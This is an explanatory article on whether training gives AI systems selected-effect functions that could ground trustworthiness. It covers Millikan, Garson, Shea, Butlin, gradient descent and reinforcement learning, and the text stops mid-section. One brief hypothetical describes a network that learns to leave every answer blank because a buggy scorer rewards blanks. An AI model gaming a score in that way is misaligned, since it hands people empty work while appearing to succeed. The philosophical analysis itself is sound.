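# Selected-effect functions in trained AI systems and whether they ground trustworthiness

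## What are selected-effect functions, machine training and trustworthiness?

A selected-effect function is an effect that past instances of a thing had and that explains why the thing exists or persists today. Ancestral animals survived and bred in part because their hearts pumped blood. This explains why hearts exist now, so on this view hearts are for pumping blood. Philosophers developed the idea mainly for organs and instincts, then extended it to words, customs and tools. Some now apply it to artificial intelligence. AI systems also have a history of success, since developers adjust them step by step toward better performance and people keep building the types of system that have served them well.

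In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, the philosophers Simion and Kelp (2023) defend a larger claim about AI that builds on this one. On their account, a thing's history gives it a function, and the function gives it a norm, meaning a standard of correct or incorrect working. The norm gives it an obligation, and a thing is trustworthy to do a task if it has a strong disposition to meet its obligations to do that task. For example, if a type of program that looks for tumours in medical scans persists because programs of that type have found tumours, then finding tumours is its function. A copy that misses ordinary tumours works incorrectly, falls short of an obligation and is to that extent untrustworthy.

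### Functions and their histories

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thudding noise. Doctors use the noise in diagnosis, but biologists don't consider it the heart's function. What distinguishes a function from a side effect?

Garson's *Function and Teleology* describes two puzzling features of statements about function. First, they explain why something exists. "Kidneys are for filtering blood" is offered as a reason why animals have kidneys, but a kidney has to exist before it can filter anything, so the effect seems to produce its own cause. Second, they set a standard. A diseased kidney that cannot filter blood still ought, in some sense, to filter it. A camera's standard comes from its manufacturer, who made it to take pictures, but kidneys have no manufacturer unless a god made them.

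In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a formula meant to cover organs and artefacts alike. The function of X is Z when:

- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Windscreen wipers are on the car because they clear water, and the clearing results from their being there. Hearts likewise exist because they pump blood, and the pumping results from their presence. Hearts also thud, but thudding fails the first condition because it doesn't explain why hearts exist. Twenty years later, Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credited Wright's article with decisively changing the direction of the debate.

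Wright's formula counts too many effects as functions. In 1976 Christopher Boorse described a laboratory hose that springs a leak and gives off a noxious gas. Any scientist who comes close enough to seal the hose passes out, so the leak stays. Knocking out scientists is a result of the leak and also the reason it persists, so both of Wright's conditions hold, but nobody thinks that the leak is *for* knocking out scientists, or for anything else. Boorse also gave a more everyday example. Obesity can make a person sedentary, and a sedentary life can keep the person obese, yet it would be bizarre to call a sedentary life the function of obesity.

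Many philosophers concluded that an effect must have been selected for to count as a function, and that helping its own cause to last is not enough. Hearts that pumped well won out over hearts that pumped badly, but the leak did not win out over other leaks by being better at knocking out scientists. On the resulting theory, which Neander defended in *Functions as Selected Effects*, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Many writers call this the etiological theory, from the Greek word for cause, but Amundson and Lauder preferred "selected effect" in *Function without purpose* because they found it less confusing.

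Selection also removes the appearance of backward causation, because a trait's past effects, rather than its future ones, explain why it exists today. In a more recent statement of the theory, Garson gives the example of zebra stripes, which seem to deter biting flies. On his account, stripes deterred flies in the past, so striped zebras left more offspring than plain ones, and that is part of why there are striped zebras today.

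Ruth Millikan, the theory's other main architect, gave it a more general form, which she summarised in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989). On her account, there are roughly two ways for a thing to have a function F. It may be a copy of earlier things that did F, and exist because they did F. Or it may come from a producer that has F as its own function and normally achieves F by making things of this sort. Functions of the second kind are called "derived". A can opener built on a wholly new principle has the derived function of opening cans, even if nothing like it has ever opened one, because the intention behind it had that purpose. Millikan applied the definition to learned behaviour, customs and grammatical forms as well as to organs, and Garson has since widened selection to cover things that outlast their rivals without reproducing.

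Most defenders of the selected-effect theory look only at recent selection, so that a trait's function is whatever has kept it in the population lately. This lets them handle traits whose use has disappeared or changed. The human appendix and the remnant eyes of cave fish descend from organs that were once useful, and biologists call them functionless rather than broken. Plants of the genus *Dalechampia* probably first used resin as a defence against herbivores and later as a reward for pollinators.

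Selected-effect theories differ on how much competition selection needs. *Etiological Theories of Function* (Buller 1998) separates a strong version of the theory from a weak one. The strong version requires that selection favoured the trait over some alternative because of the effect. The weak version requires only that the effect helped earlier bearers to reproduce and so helped the trait to recur. Suppose a gene spreads through a small population by chance until every member has it. The environment then changes, and without the gene they would all have died. The gene exists today partly because of its effect, but selection never favoured it over an alternative for that effect, so it has a function only on the weak version.

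Because selected-effect functions depend entirely on history, a perfect copy without that history has no functions at all. Millikan openly accepts this. She imagines scattered molecules that happen to collide and form an exact double of a living person. The thing in the double's chest pumps blood as well as any heart, but pumping blood is not its function, because it isn't there as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. Ordinary accidental benefits aren't functions either. A heart's thudding may alert a doctor and save its owner's life, but thudding is not a function of hearts, because selection never favoured them for it.

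The verdict on the double seems plainly wrong to many readers. A related complaint is that William Harvey, who announced in 1628 that the heart's function was to circulate the blood, knew nothing of natural selection and so could not have meant anything about it. Millikan replies that her definition is theoretical, not an analysis of what people have in mind. It is like the definition of water as H₂O, which describes what water is whether or not people know any chemistry. On this view, the double's heart is to a real heart as fool's gold is to gold. Neander instead offered the theory as an analysis of what modern biologists mean by "function".

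In return, the historical approach explains how a thing can fail to perform its function. Because a thing's history determines its function, it can have that function even when its present condition prevents it from performing it. A can opener that will not open a can however hard one forces it is a defective can opener, and a diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. If a function were just something a thing can do now, neither would have the function it fails to perform. Garson calls functions "normative" only in the thin sense that a thing with a function can malfunction.

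Not every failure is a malfunction. A sound heart will stop in air without oxygen. A thing malfunctions when it fails to work in the way that reliably performs its function in normal conditions. Normal conditions are the circumstances in which past instances performed the function and so came to persist. They differ between species, so being under water is normal for a shark but not for a mouse. Millikan argues that only history can identify these conditions. Defining them as the conditions in which the thing works properly would be circular. Defining them as average conditions would also fail, because if someone threw every mouse but one into outer space, the average mouse would be in a vacuum, and exploding would count as normal behaviour for the survivor. Ideal conditions are the wrong standard too, because the ideal world for a mouse has no cats in it.

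Selected-effect functions differ from two other kinds of function. A design function is what the designer intended a thing to do, whether or not it succeeds. Simion and Kelp point to museums of failed inventions, whose exhibits have design functions but no record of success. A kitchen knife has both a design function and a selected-effect function, because its maker meant it to cut and people kept making knives because knives cut. A causal-role function is what a part contributes to a capacity of the whole, regardless of the part's history. The philosopher Robert Cummins developed this notion to describe how scientists explain a complex ability by breaking it down into simpler ones. Clouds have the causal-role function of making rain within the water cycle, although they are not *for* anything. The double's heart also has a causal-role function, because it keeps the blood moving.

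Teleosemantics is a family of theories in which what a state represents depends on its function. A frog's brain state might represent a fly because such states helped earlier frogs catch flies. The state would then misrepresent if a pellet triggered it.

### How machines are trained

Most of today's prominent AI systems are artificial neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, into another by multiplying, adding and applying a few simple rules, layer after layer. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. A large network has billions of weights, and engineers don't set them one by one. They usually start out random, and training changes them.

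Training needs a score. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network did on an example, so lower is better. For each weight, a computer calculates how the loss would change if that weight rose by a tiny amount. These slopes together make up the gradient, and the standard method for computing them, which works backward from the output through the layers, is backpropagation. The training program then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

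new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss)

This is gradient descent, and a network with a single weight is enough to show it. The network's output is the weight times the input, the input is 2, and the correct answer is 6. The weight should be 3 but starts at 1, so the output is 2. If the loss is the square of the error, the loss is 16 and its slope with respect to the weight is −16. With a step size of 0.05, the weight moves from 1 to 1.8, the output becomes 3.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. Further steps bring the weight closer to 3. Real training adjusts all the weights at once, usually averaging over a batch of examples before each step.

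In supervised learning, every example comes with the correct answer. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) describes the training of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that helped establish modern neural networks. AlexNet receives a picture and assigns a probability to each of 1,000 categories. The training program compares the result with the correct label, adjusts the weights and moves on to another picture. Over many rounds, the probability assigned to the correct label tends to rise. AlexNet's outputs don't affect which picture comes next.

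In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions that affect the situation it faces next. It receives a numerical reward that measures how well things went but doesn't specify the best action, and it is trained to get a high total reward over a whole run of actions. Butlin's example is DQN, a network that reached human-level play on Atari video games. DQN took the pixels on the screen as input and produced joystick moves as output, and its reward was the game score.

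A good move in such a game often earns nothing at the time, so the training method has to pass credit back to it. DQN does so by estimating a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s: the total reward to expect after taking that action. After every move the estimate shifts in the direction of the "temporal difference error",

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose all the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and one move opens a door behind which a second move scores 10 points and ends the game. The first time through, only the second move gains: its error is 10, and if the estimate moves halfway it rises to 5. The next time the system opens the door, the error for that move is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0, or 4.5. The estimate for opening the door now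 rises too, although opening it has never scored a point directly.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained in several stages. The first and usually the largest is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next word. It receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every possible next "token", which is a word or a piece of one). The correct answer is the word that actually comes next in the text, so nobody has to label anything. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that word. A probability of 10% gives a loss of about 2.3, and 50% gives about 0.7. Training on trillions of words in this way produces a network that can continue almost any kind of text, whether true or false, polite or abusive.

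A pretrained network does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further, which they call fine-tuning. They often begin with examples of good answers, using the same next-word loss, and then use human ratings. In a common version, people see two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning on the language model. This stage adjusts the weights toward answers that raters tend to like or, more exactly, answers the reward model predicts they will like. For mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. When training ends, the weights usually stay fixed, and the developer runs many identical copies for users.

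### Trust and reliance

People rely on many things they would not ordinarily say they trust, such as a chair or tomorrow's weather. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells an example that the philosopher Katherine Hawley used to illustrate the difference. A colleague who misjudges quantities always brings too much lunch, and you get to eat the leftovers. You may come to rely on them and stop bringing your own food, without trusting your colleague to bring you lunch. If one day there is nothing left over, you go hungry, but you have no complaint against your colleague, who never undertook to feed you.

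In a variant of the story, you and the colleague regularly enjoy eating together. They tell you what they plan to bring tomorrow, and you say how much you are looking forward to it. If they then bring nothing, you might reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology. For Hawley, betrayal distinguishes misplaced trust from misplaced reliance, which warrants only disappointment. If a shelf gives way under a vase, for example, it makes no sense to feel betrayed by the shelf.

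So trust seems to be reliance plus something. Annette Baier thought that to trust people is to count on them to act out of goodwill toward you, and not from fear or habit. For Hawley, motives do not matter. To trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. Tallant (2022), in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, replaces the commitment with an "ought". In his final version, you trust someone to do something if you believe that they ought to do it and would do it if called upon.

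Hawley illustrates the difference between a commitment and an obligation with two armed strangers who meet in a lawless desert. Each is obliged not to kill the other, but neither has promised anything, even tacitly. Hawley concludes that neither trust nor distrust is appropriate between them, which suggests that an obligation alone is not enough to make either appropriate. Tallant replies that people can trust even where trust is not appropriate. A stranger who believes that the other ought not to shoot, and would not, trusts the other, wisely or not.

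Paul Faulkner accepts both uses of "trust". Predictive trust, in his terms, means relying on another party and believing that they will prove dependable. It can lead to disappointment but not betrayal. Affective trust adds the expectation that the other party *ought* to prove dependable, and will do so for that reason. It would be natural to trust a machine in the predictive sense, but whether anyone can properly trust one in a richer sense is disputed. Karen Jones holds that only something with a will can be trusted. She allows trust in agents, "natural or artificial", but only reliance on machinery.

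Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted. Either can occur without the other. A swindler's victim, for example, trusts someone who isn't trustworthy. Both are often specific to a task. You might trust a neighbour to water your plants but not to look after your daughter, and the neighbour might be trustworthy only for the first task.

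## Does training count as a selection process?

Simion and Kelp's argument starts from functions, so it applies to an AI system only if the system's history has given it one. Training looks like a promising source, because a network begins with random weights, receives scores for its outputs and ends up doing something useful as a result. But a history of improvement may not be enough. Millikan requires copying, Garson requires competition within a population, and the philosopher Nicholas Shea requires one of a short list of processes.

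### Two ways to train a single weight

A model with one weight is small enough to check against each theory. It multiplies its input x by a weight w. Its only training example has an input of 1 and a correct answer of 1, so the output is simply w, and w should be 1. The loss is the squared error, (w − 1)², and its slope is 2(w − 1). With a step size of 0.25, each step of gradient descent gives

new w = w − 0.25 × 2(w − 1) = (w + 1) / 2

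which takes the weight halfway to 1. From 0.2 it moves to 0.6 and then to 0.8, while the loss falls from 0.64 to 0.16 to 0.04. The computer never holds two candidate weights. It overwrites 0.2 with 0.6, and 0.2 is gone.

A different program could reach the same weights by trial and error. It makes ten copies of the starting weight, adds a random number to each, tries them all and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Suppose nine of the ten fall between −0.3 and 0.5, and the tenth is 0.6. The program keeps 0.6, deletes the rest, then makes ten altered copies of 0.6 and keeps 0.8. Both programs pass through 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, but only the trial-and-error program chose 0.6 over alternatives.

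### Copies and their ancestors

Millikan's basic kind of function, which she calls direct, rests on copying. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the free energy principle*, set out her clauses from 1984. Roughly, B is a copy of A when B shares certain properties with A, natural laws explain why, and by those laws B would have differed in the same respects if A had. A photocopy passes, because a different letter on the original would have meant a different letter on the copy. Things that descend from the same model by repeated copying form a "reproductively established family". A member of such a family has the function F if:

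- some of its ancestors did F;
- they did F because of a character that the family shares, and this character went together with doing F across a group that included those ancestors and other things without the character; and
- this link between the character and F helps to explain why the member exists.

The trial-and-error search meets these clauses if the character is "greater than one half" and F is "giving an output near 1". Of the ten weights tried, only 0.6 had the character, and its output was the nearest to 1. The program copied 0.6 for that reason, which is why the present weight exists.

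Gradient descent does not easily satisfy the last clause. The weight 0.6 led to 0.8, but not because 0.6 did well. Every weight in such a run has exactly one successor, however badly it performs, and a weight of −5 would have led to −2. Performance affects the successor's value but not whether there is one. In natural selection, by contrast, good performers leave more descendants than bad ones.

Even the copying depends on the step size. If the weight had started at 0.4 instead of 0.2, its next values would have been 0.7 and 0.85, so later values do depend on earlier ones. But the gap between the two runs halves at every step, from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.05. With a step size of 0.5, the gap disappears after one step because the formula becomes "new w = 1" for any old weight. Training still works perfectly, but the new weight inherits nothing from the old one. In large networks, though, one step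 usually changes each weight only slightly, so each version closely resembles the last.

Mann and Pain suggest a looser reading on which a system's later stages can count as copies of its earlier ones. They have in mind systems that keep returning to the same states, such as a bacterium that maintains its membrane. This reading fits a training run that has settled, but not the earlier part of the run, when no state recurs. Once w is 1, the slope is zero, so the next step leaves w at 1, and it stays there because its output is right. Mann and Pain accept a reviewer's complaint that their reading stretches Millikan's notion almost too far.

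Human learning raises a similar difficulty. In *Learning and Selection*, Kingsbury (2008) uses a definition by David Hull and two colleagues, on which selection consists of repeated cycles of copying and variation in which some variants leave more copies than others because of how they interact with their environment. Kingsbury imagines a gardener who spends five years learning to grow tomatoes. The gardener guesses that a certain variety will thrive in untreated soil, then revises the guess to include more acid, and later to include acid and nutrients. Failed guesses have no descendants, but neither does the final guess, because it works so well that the gardener stops revising it. The definition requires reproduction, and the final guess survives without it, as does a weight that has reached 1.

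Reinforcement learning fits the idea of selection better than supervised learning does. Kingsbury's most convincing example of learning as selection is a pigeon in a box that pecks and scratches at various things until pecking a button happens to bring food. Button-pecking then becomes more frequent and other behaviour less so. A game-playing network such as DQN also starts by trying different moves, and moves that lead to reward become more common. One peck doesn't directly cause the next, since some inner state of the bird causes both. Kingsbury answers that a mother's heart doesn't directly cause her child's heart either, and hearts are the standard example of things with selected-effect functions. If that answer is right, rewarded moves have both ancestors and rivals. In supervised learning there are no rivals, because the training program calculates each correction directly from the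 right answer.

### Lasting longer than the neighbours

Garson's generalised theory drops the copying requirement. A thing can acquire a function by outlasting other members of its population, as long as its effects explain why it lasted. The theory suits processes such as the selection of synapses, the connections between brain cells. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, describe how the developing brain first makes far more connections than survive. Connections between cells that tend to fire together remain, and most of the others disappear. A surviving synapse need not be a copy of an earlier one.

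Without the restriction to populations, the theory would assign functions to things that have none. Kingsbury describes rocks on a beach, where waves grind the soft ones to sand and leave the hard ones. This is mere sorting, and nobody thinks a rock's hardness is *for* resisting waves. Garson can exclude the rocks because they don't compete, in that hard rocks don't last at the expense of soft ones.

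Gradient descent on one weight fails Garson's test because the run has only one candidate at a time, but the trial-and-error search passes because ten weights compete for a single place.

In a large network, however, the connections themselves might form a population. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random starting weights as abundant variation and gradient descent as a selective force, which strengthens patterns of weights that reduce the error and weakens the others. This is much closer to synapse selection than the one-weight model is. Connections also affect one another's growth. Suppose two weights contribute to the same output, and the first has an input twice as large as the second. The error's slope is twice as steep for the first weight, so that weight grows twice as fast and removes most of the error. Both stop growing when the error is gone, and the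 second stays small partly because the first has already removed most of it.

Still, ordinary gradient descent doesn't remove connections. A connection with a tiny weight stays in the network, and its weight may grow again later. Some developers "prune" their networks by deleting the weakest connections, which more closely resembles what happens in the brain. It is also unclear whether the connections of one network are a population in the required sense. Roloff discusses the same problem for animal learning in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, and considers it the hardest part of showing that learning confers functions of Garson's kind.

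### Learning from feedback

Shea's approach makes it unnecessary to find a population. On his definition, producing a certain outcome is a "stabilised function" of a system if doing so has contributed in one of three ways:

- to the evolutionary success of systems that produce it;
- through learning from feedback, to the system's own disposition to produce it; or
- to the survival of the system, if the system is an organism.

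Butlin explains that Shea prefers a list because general formulas such as Wright's include cases like the leaking gas hose. The leak doesn't evolve or learn and isn't an organism.

The one-weight run fits the learning clause, because Shea allows for learning in which a near miss, or the bad result of a failure, makes success more likely next time. So it doesn't matter that the weight 0.8 arose from the errors of 0.2 and 0.6 and had no earlier success.

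But Shea also requires robustness for the functions he uses to explain representation, meaning that the system must produce the outcome in response to a range of inputs and across a range of relevant conditions. The one-weight model has only received one input. AlexNet, the image classifier, has a better claim to robustness because it can give the same label to many different pictures of pandas.

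Other writers have used Shea's theory to bring AI systems into teleosemantics. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) presents it as relaxing older theories' demand for an evolutionary history, so that a system's internal states can come to represent things once the system learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) goes through Shea's three processes and looks to machine learning for the one that applies to language models.

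Shea's definition counts training as a source of functions because training is learning, but it leaves open whether training is selection. He also meant the definition to help explain mental representation, not to analyse biological function, and he regards both kinds of function as descriptive. Deriving an obligation from a stabilised function would therefore require a further argument.

### Adjusting one system or choosing among many

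Gradient descent seems to adjust a network rather than select one, much as a guitarist tightens a string until it sounds right. García-Valdecasas and Deacon describe natural selection as a passive filter that lets through only some of the surplus variants organisms produce. Gradient descent has no surplus to filter, and it generates the new weights itself, in the same calculation that measures the current weights' error.

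Those who count training as selection have mostly answered a different objection, that mutations are random while changes to weights are not. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call training a form of artificial selection, in which weights that reduce the error are more likely to stay. They see the lack of randomness as the crucial difference from natural selection, but argue that it is irrelevant to functions, because an optimising process creates a clear sense of a goal, and of normal and abnormal ways to pursue it, whether or not the changes are random. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) also holds that gradient descent performs cumulative selection on a network's weights, even though the gradient biases the variation.

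They are right that randomness isn't required. None of Millikan's clauses mentions it, and Garson's theory doesn't need it. But the guitar-string objection concerns the absence of rivals. A run with a single set of weights has none, so the objection would stand even if training changed the weights at random.

The gradient does not supply the rivals, because selected-effect functions depend on what past instances actually did. When w is 0.2, the slope is −1.6, which means that a weight of 0.21 would have had a loss about 0.016 lower. In a sense, the calculation compares 0.2 with its neighbours on either side, but the program never tried 0.19 or 0.21, so neither had any effects.

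A mathematical result makes the absence of rivals look less important. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a method that randomly changes a network's weights and keeps or rejects the changes according to their effect on the loss. They proved that, as the changes become very small, the method becomes equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added. Averaged over many independent runs, it is equivalent to gradient descent without the noise. In simulations, the two also matched with larger changes, in both shallow and deep networks.

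A process that tries out alternatives and one that doesn't can produce much the same network. It would be strange if finding tumours were a function of one network and not of the other. Selected-effect theorists might accept that difference, since they already accept that an accidental double of a human heart has no function. But the double has no relevant past, whereas both networks have their weights because of how well earlier weights performed.

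Butlin's defence of training relies on this common feature. Training, he argues, preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies those that have the wrong ones. He finds the same five elements in learning and natural selection:

- an entity whose features can persist or change;
- an environment;
- inputs from the environment;
- outputs that affect it; and
- feedback that determines which features persist.

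The entity is a population in evolution and a single system in learning. Butlin admits that the analogy is imperfect, but his conditions exclude things that merely move downhill. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley also follows a slope and stops where the slope is zero, but its resting place has no function, and no feedback on its outputs put it there.

"Preserves" is too strong a word for the early part of a run. In the one-weight example, no value lasted for more than a single step. The word is more plausible for parts of a large network. Suppose that adjustment produces a group of weights that responds to the black-and-white pattern of a panda's face. The group may then last through thousands of further steps because it keeps the loss down, and training would have changed it if it had raised the loss.

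This satisfies the basic idea of a selected-effect function, but so does the gas leak, so the case for training must rest on a difference between the two. No process would have altered the leak to make it better at knocking out scientists. Training repeatedly alters a system in response to its failures, and so can build complicated abilities. That may be enough for theorists who wanted selection mainly to explain how useful complexity arises, but supervised training falls short for those who think a function requires victory over actual rivals.

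### Functions inherited from the training method

Whether or not a network ever had rivals, it could also have one of Millikan's derived functions, which a product gets from its producer. Some things have the function of producing a match with something else. Roloff illustrates this with Millikan's example of the chameleon, whose skin has the function of matching whatever the animal sits on. If the chameleon sits on a leaf of a shade that no chameleon has met before, its skin has the function, for the moment, of turning that shade.

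The products of a selected mechanism can have functions too. A honeybee that has found nectar performs a dance whose form depends on where the nectar is, and other bees fly there. A dance that indicates the southeast has the function of sending bees southeast, even if no bee has ever performed that exact dance, because selection acted on the mechanism that produces dances. Roloff stresses that a product can inherit a function even if its producer made it in only roughly the normal way.

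A training method resembles the bee's dance mechanism. Developers have copied backpropagation from project to project because it has given them networks that work. It therefore plausibly has its own function, which is to produce a network that fits whatever examples a developer supplies. If the examples are labelled photographs, the resulting network has the derived function of labelling photographs. The network would have this function even if gradient descent adjusted a single system throughout, because the competition was among training methods.

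Roloff notes that a producer with no function cannot pass one on, so a newly invented training method would give a network no derived function unless its inventor's intentions supplied one. A network's derived function also cannot extend beyond the function of the method that produced it.

Garson concedes that derived functions could cover the products of learning but finds them a cumbersome addition. Capraru objects that they split the theory in two, because direct functions come from a history of selection while derived functions come from the present activity of some mechanism. Roloff replies that a derived function is only a more specific description of the producer's function, so both come from the same history of selection.

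The choice between the theories can affect what function a thing has. Garson and David Papineau discuss drugs such as nicotine, which trigger the brain's learning signal without the rewarding experience that normally causes it. The brain then reinforces whatever behaviour obtained the drug. On the generalised theory, this behaviour acquires the function of obtaining the drug. Roloff argues that it also has derived functions, because the learning mechanism still works roughly as it normally does.

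Suppose a bug in a scoring program gives full marks to blank answers, and a network trained on those scores learns to leave every answer blank. If training counts as selection, then leaving answers blank is arguably the network's function. If its function instead derives from the training method, the network may still have the function of answering questions, and its blank answers would be failures.

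### Three histories

Writers who attribute selected-effect functions to AI systems do not all appeal to the same history. Butlin and J. Adam Carter, a philosopher who has responded to Simion and Kelp, both appeal to changes in the weights during a training run.

Developers also choose among trained versions. They commonly train several networks from different random starting points or with different step sizes, save snapshots along the way, test these versions on examples held back from training, and release the best. The rival versions actually exist, and release involves copying in the fullest sense, because every released copy matches the winning file number for number and would have differed if the winner had. So a copy can meet all of Millikan's clauses as soon as it is made. It exists because its ancestor did well in the tests and other versions did worse. The winning file itself has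 only been sorted, like a hard rock on a beach, unless developers use it as the starting point for another round.

Simion and Kelp appeal instead to the continued use of a type of product, such as a tumour detector. The weights need not pass from one product to the next, since a new model may start from random weights and inherit only its predecessor's design and training method.

| Theory | Weight changes within a run | Choice among trained versions | Survival of a product type |
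|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan, direct functions | Doubtful, since each version has one successor however it performs | Yes, for copies of the winner | Yes, if makers copy products because they worked |
| Millikan, derived functions | Yes, if the training method has a function | Yes, if the testing procedure has a function | Not needed |
| Garson | Not for a single weight; arguable for the connections of a large network | Yes, if there are repeated rounds | Yes, if the products compete |
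| Shea | Yes, as learning from feedback | Possibly, as cultural selection | Yes, as cultural selection |

These histories give a system its function at different times. When a wholly new type of tumour detector arrives at its first hospital, it has been through training and testing, but no product of its type has survived in use. It therefore has no selected-effect function yet on the history that Simion and Kelp rely on. The histories may also select for different effects. Developers might choose a version for its accuracy on stored scans, while hospitals keep buying it because it is fast.

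They also give functions to different things. On Butlin's account, training gives functions to features of a network, such as combinations of weights. But a whole does not acquire a function just because its parts have them. Kingsbury imagines a blade, a cog and a handle, each from another device, coming together by accident into something that happens to open cans. Each part keeps its own function, but the assembled device isn't for anything. So the useful features of a network could all have functions without the network as a whole being for detecting tumours. Simion and Kelp need a function that belongs to the whole system, since the system is what a doctor would trust. Developers' choices and survival in use both act on whole systems, and a derived function would also belong to the whole network.

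## What is a trained classifier or game player for?

If training does confer functions, the obvious answers are that AlexNet, which learned from labelled photographs, is for classifying pictures and that DQN, which learned from game scores, is for scoring points. According to Butlin, supervised learning like AlexNet's gives functions to features of a network, while reinforcement learning like DQN's also gives the whole system a goal and so makes it an agent, meaning something that acts.

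### Why a classifier meets Dretske's conditions

Butlin starts from a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske, for whom an action is behaviour governed by thought. On this theory, an output of type B is an action when an internal state of type R causes it and:

- R-states go along with some feature E of the environment;
- the system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state; and
- this learning happens partly because R-states go along with E.

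Suppose a bird is learning to eat red pellets, and its visual system enters a certain state whenever one is in view. The bird pecks at a few pellets, finds them good to eat, and so forms a connection between that state and pecking. If the state had occurred at random, pecking in response would seldom have brought food, and the connection would not have formed. Dretske concludes that the state now represents red pellets. In a minimal sense, the bird thinks there is a red pellet in front of it and acts on the thought.

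The learning requirement excludes simple devices and plants. A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with low temperatures and turns on the heating, and the scarlet gilia, a wildflower, changes its flower colour in midsummer, but neither learned to do so. Daniel Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning, when evolution or design could also have set it up. Butlin suggests that an agent needs some independence from what its designers knew, but he largely sets the question aside. He objects that the conditions are too weak even with the learning requirement.

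AlexNet meets all three of Dretske's conditions. After some training, a certain pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas, and the network gives "panda" a high probability when that pattern occurs. It learned to do so because of this correlation. Without it, the label would often have been wrong, and training would have changed the weights. Labelling a picture "panda" therefore counts as an action under Dretske's conditions. Butlin finds this unacceptable because AlexNet doesn't pursue anything. It performs a function, but hearts also perform functions and are not agents.

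A defender of Dretske could reply that AlexNet is a very modest agent. Butlin needs a difference between AlexNet and DQN that matters for agency if he is to answer with more than an opposing intuition, and he finds one in how they learned.

### How reinforcement learning gives a system a goal

AlexNet's answers did not affect which picture came next, but each of DQN's moves helped determine the situation it faced next. A system like DQN can do well by choosing a move for the situation it leads to, even if the move itself earns nothing. Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental.

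DQN learned it through the temporal-difference error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next move, minus the current estimate. Suppose a move earns no reward and currently has an estimated value of 2. The best move in the resulting situation has an estimated value of 10, and the discount is 0.9. The error is

0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7

so the training program raises the estimate for the first move. If it goes halfway, from 2 to 5.5, that move now looks better than one that scores 5 points at once and leads nowhere.

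R-Max and Monte Carlo control produce instrumental behaviour in other ways. R-Max keeps tables of the situation and reward to expect after each move, and uses them to look several moves ahead. Monte Carlo control plays many games to the end and averages the total reward that followed each move, without recording where the move led. Butlin counts systems of both kinds as agents, because the effects of their outputs on later inputs shaped what they learned. He excludes a planning program that works from a complete map supplied by its programmer, since it learns nothing. He also excludes most programs that choose repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts because, although they learn, their choices never change the situation they face.

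Butlin therefore replaces Dretske's conditions with what he calls the instrumental view. On this view, an agent produces some of its outputs selectively because of a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. To be sensitive in this way, the process must be influenced by information about how outputs lead from one input to the next, and it must function to promote a certain kind of feedback over a whole episode, such as a game.

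He separates goals from functions in the same way. Functions belong to features that training has stabilised, such as a group of weights in AlexNet that responds to pandas, but a goal belongs to a whole system, because only the whole system interacts with its environment over an episode. One can judge each of DQN's moves by what it contributes to the final score, whereas each of AlexNet's labels is right or wrong on its own.

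If Butlin is right, a standard applies to a trained game player as a whole, even if selection acted only on its parts. His argument does not establish such a standard for a tumour detector trained on labelled scans, so any function of the whole detector must come from something else, such as the developers' choice among trained versions.

### Frozen players and mimics

Butlin prefers to define agents by their actions, and actions by their causes. On his view, a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does. Engineers often stop training once a system plays well enough, and then run it with fixed weights. It is still an agent on this view, because the same learning still explains its moves. If agents were defined by a capacity to learn, DQN would stop being an agent when its training ended, and an untrained network making random moves would already be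 one.

Mimics are a harder case. Suppose engineers record which move DQN makes in every situation and then use supervised learning to train a second network to make the same moves. The copy plays exactly as well as DQN, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its training only compared each move with the recorded one and ignored the move's consequences. DQN makes the moves because they are useful, so their usefulness also explains why they appear in the recordings, but the second training process did not respond to usefulness.

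So two systems can behave identically in every situation although only one of them has a goal. Butlin accepts this, just as selected-effect theorists accept that a chance duplicate of a heart has no function. But the mimic isn't a chance duplicate, because its moves would have been different if DQN's moves had been different. This dependence is similar to what Millikan requires for copying, and the engineers presumably copied DQN because it won games. On Millikan's account, winning games could then be a function of the mimic, even if the mimic has no goal in Butlin's sense.

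### Flies and small dark things

There are many ways to describe what these systems did in training besides "responding to pandas" and "scoring points". AlexNet's panda weights also responded to black-and-white patches, and their history of success may not show whether they are for responding to pandas or to patches.

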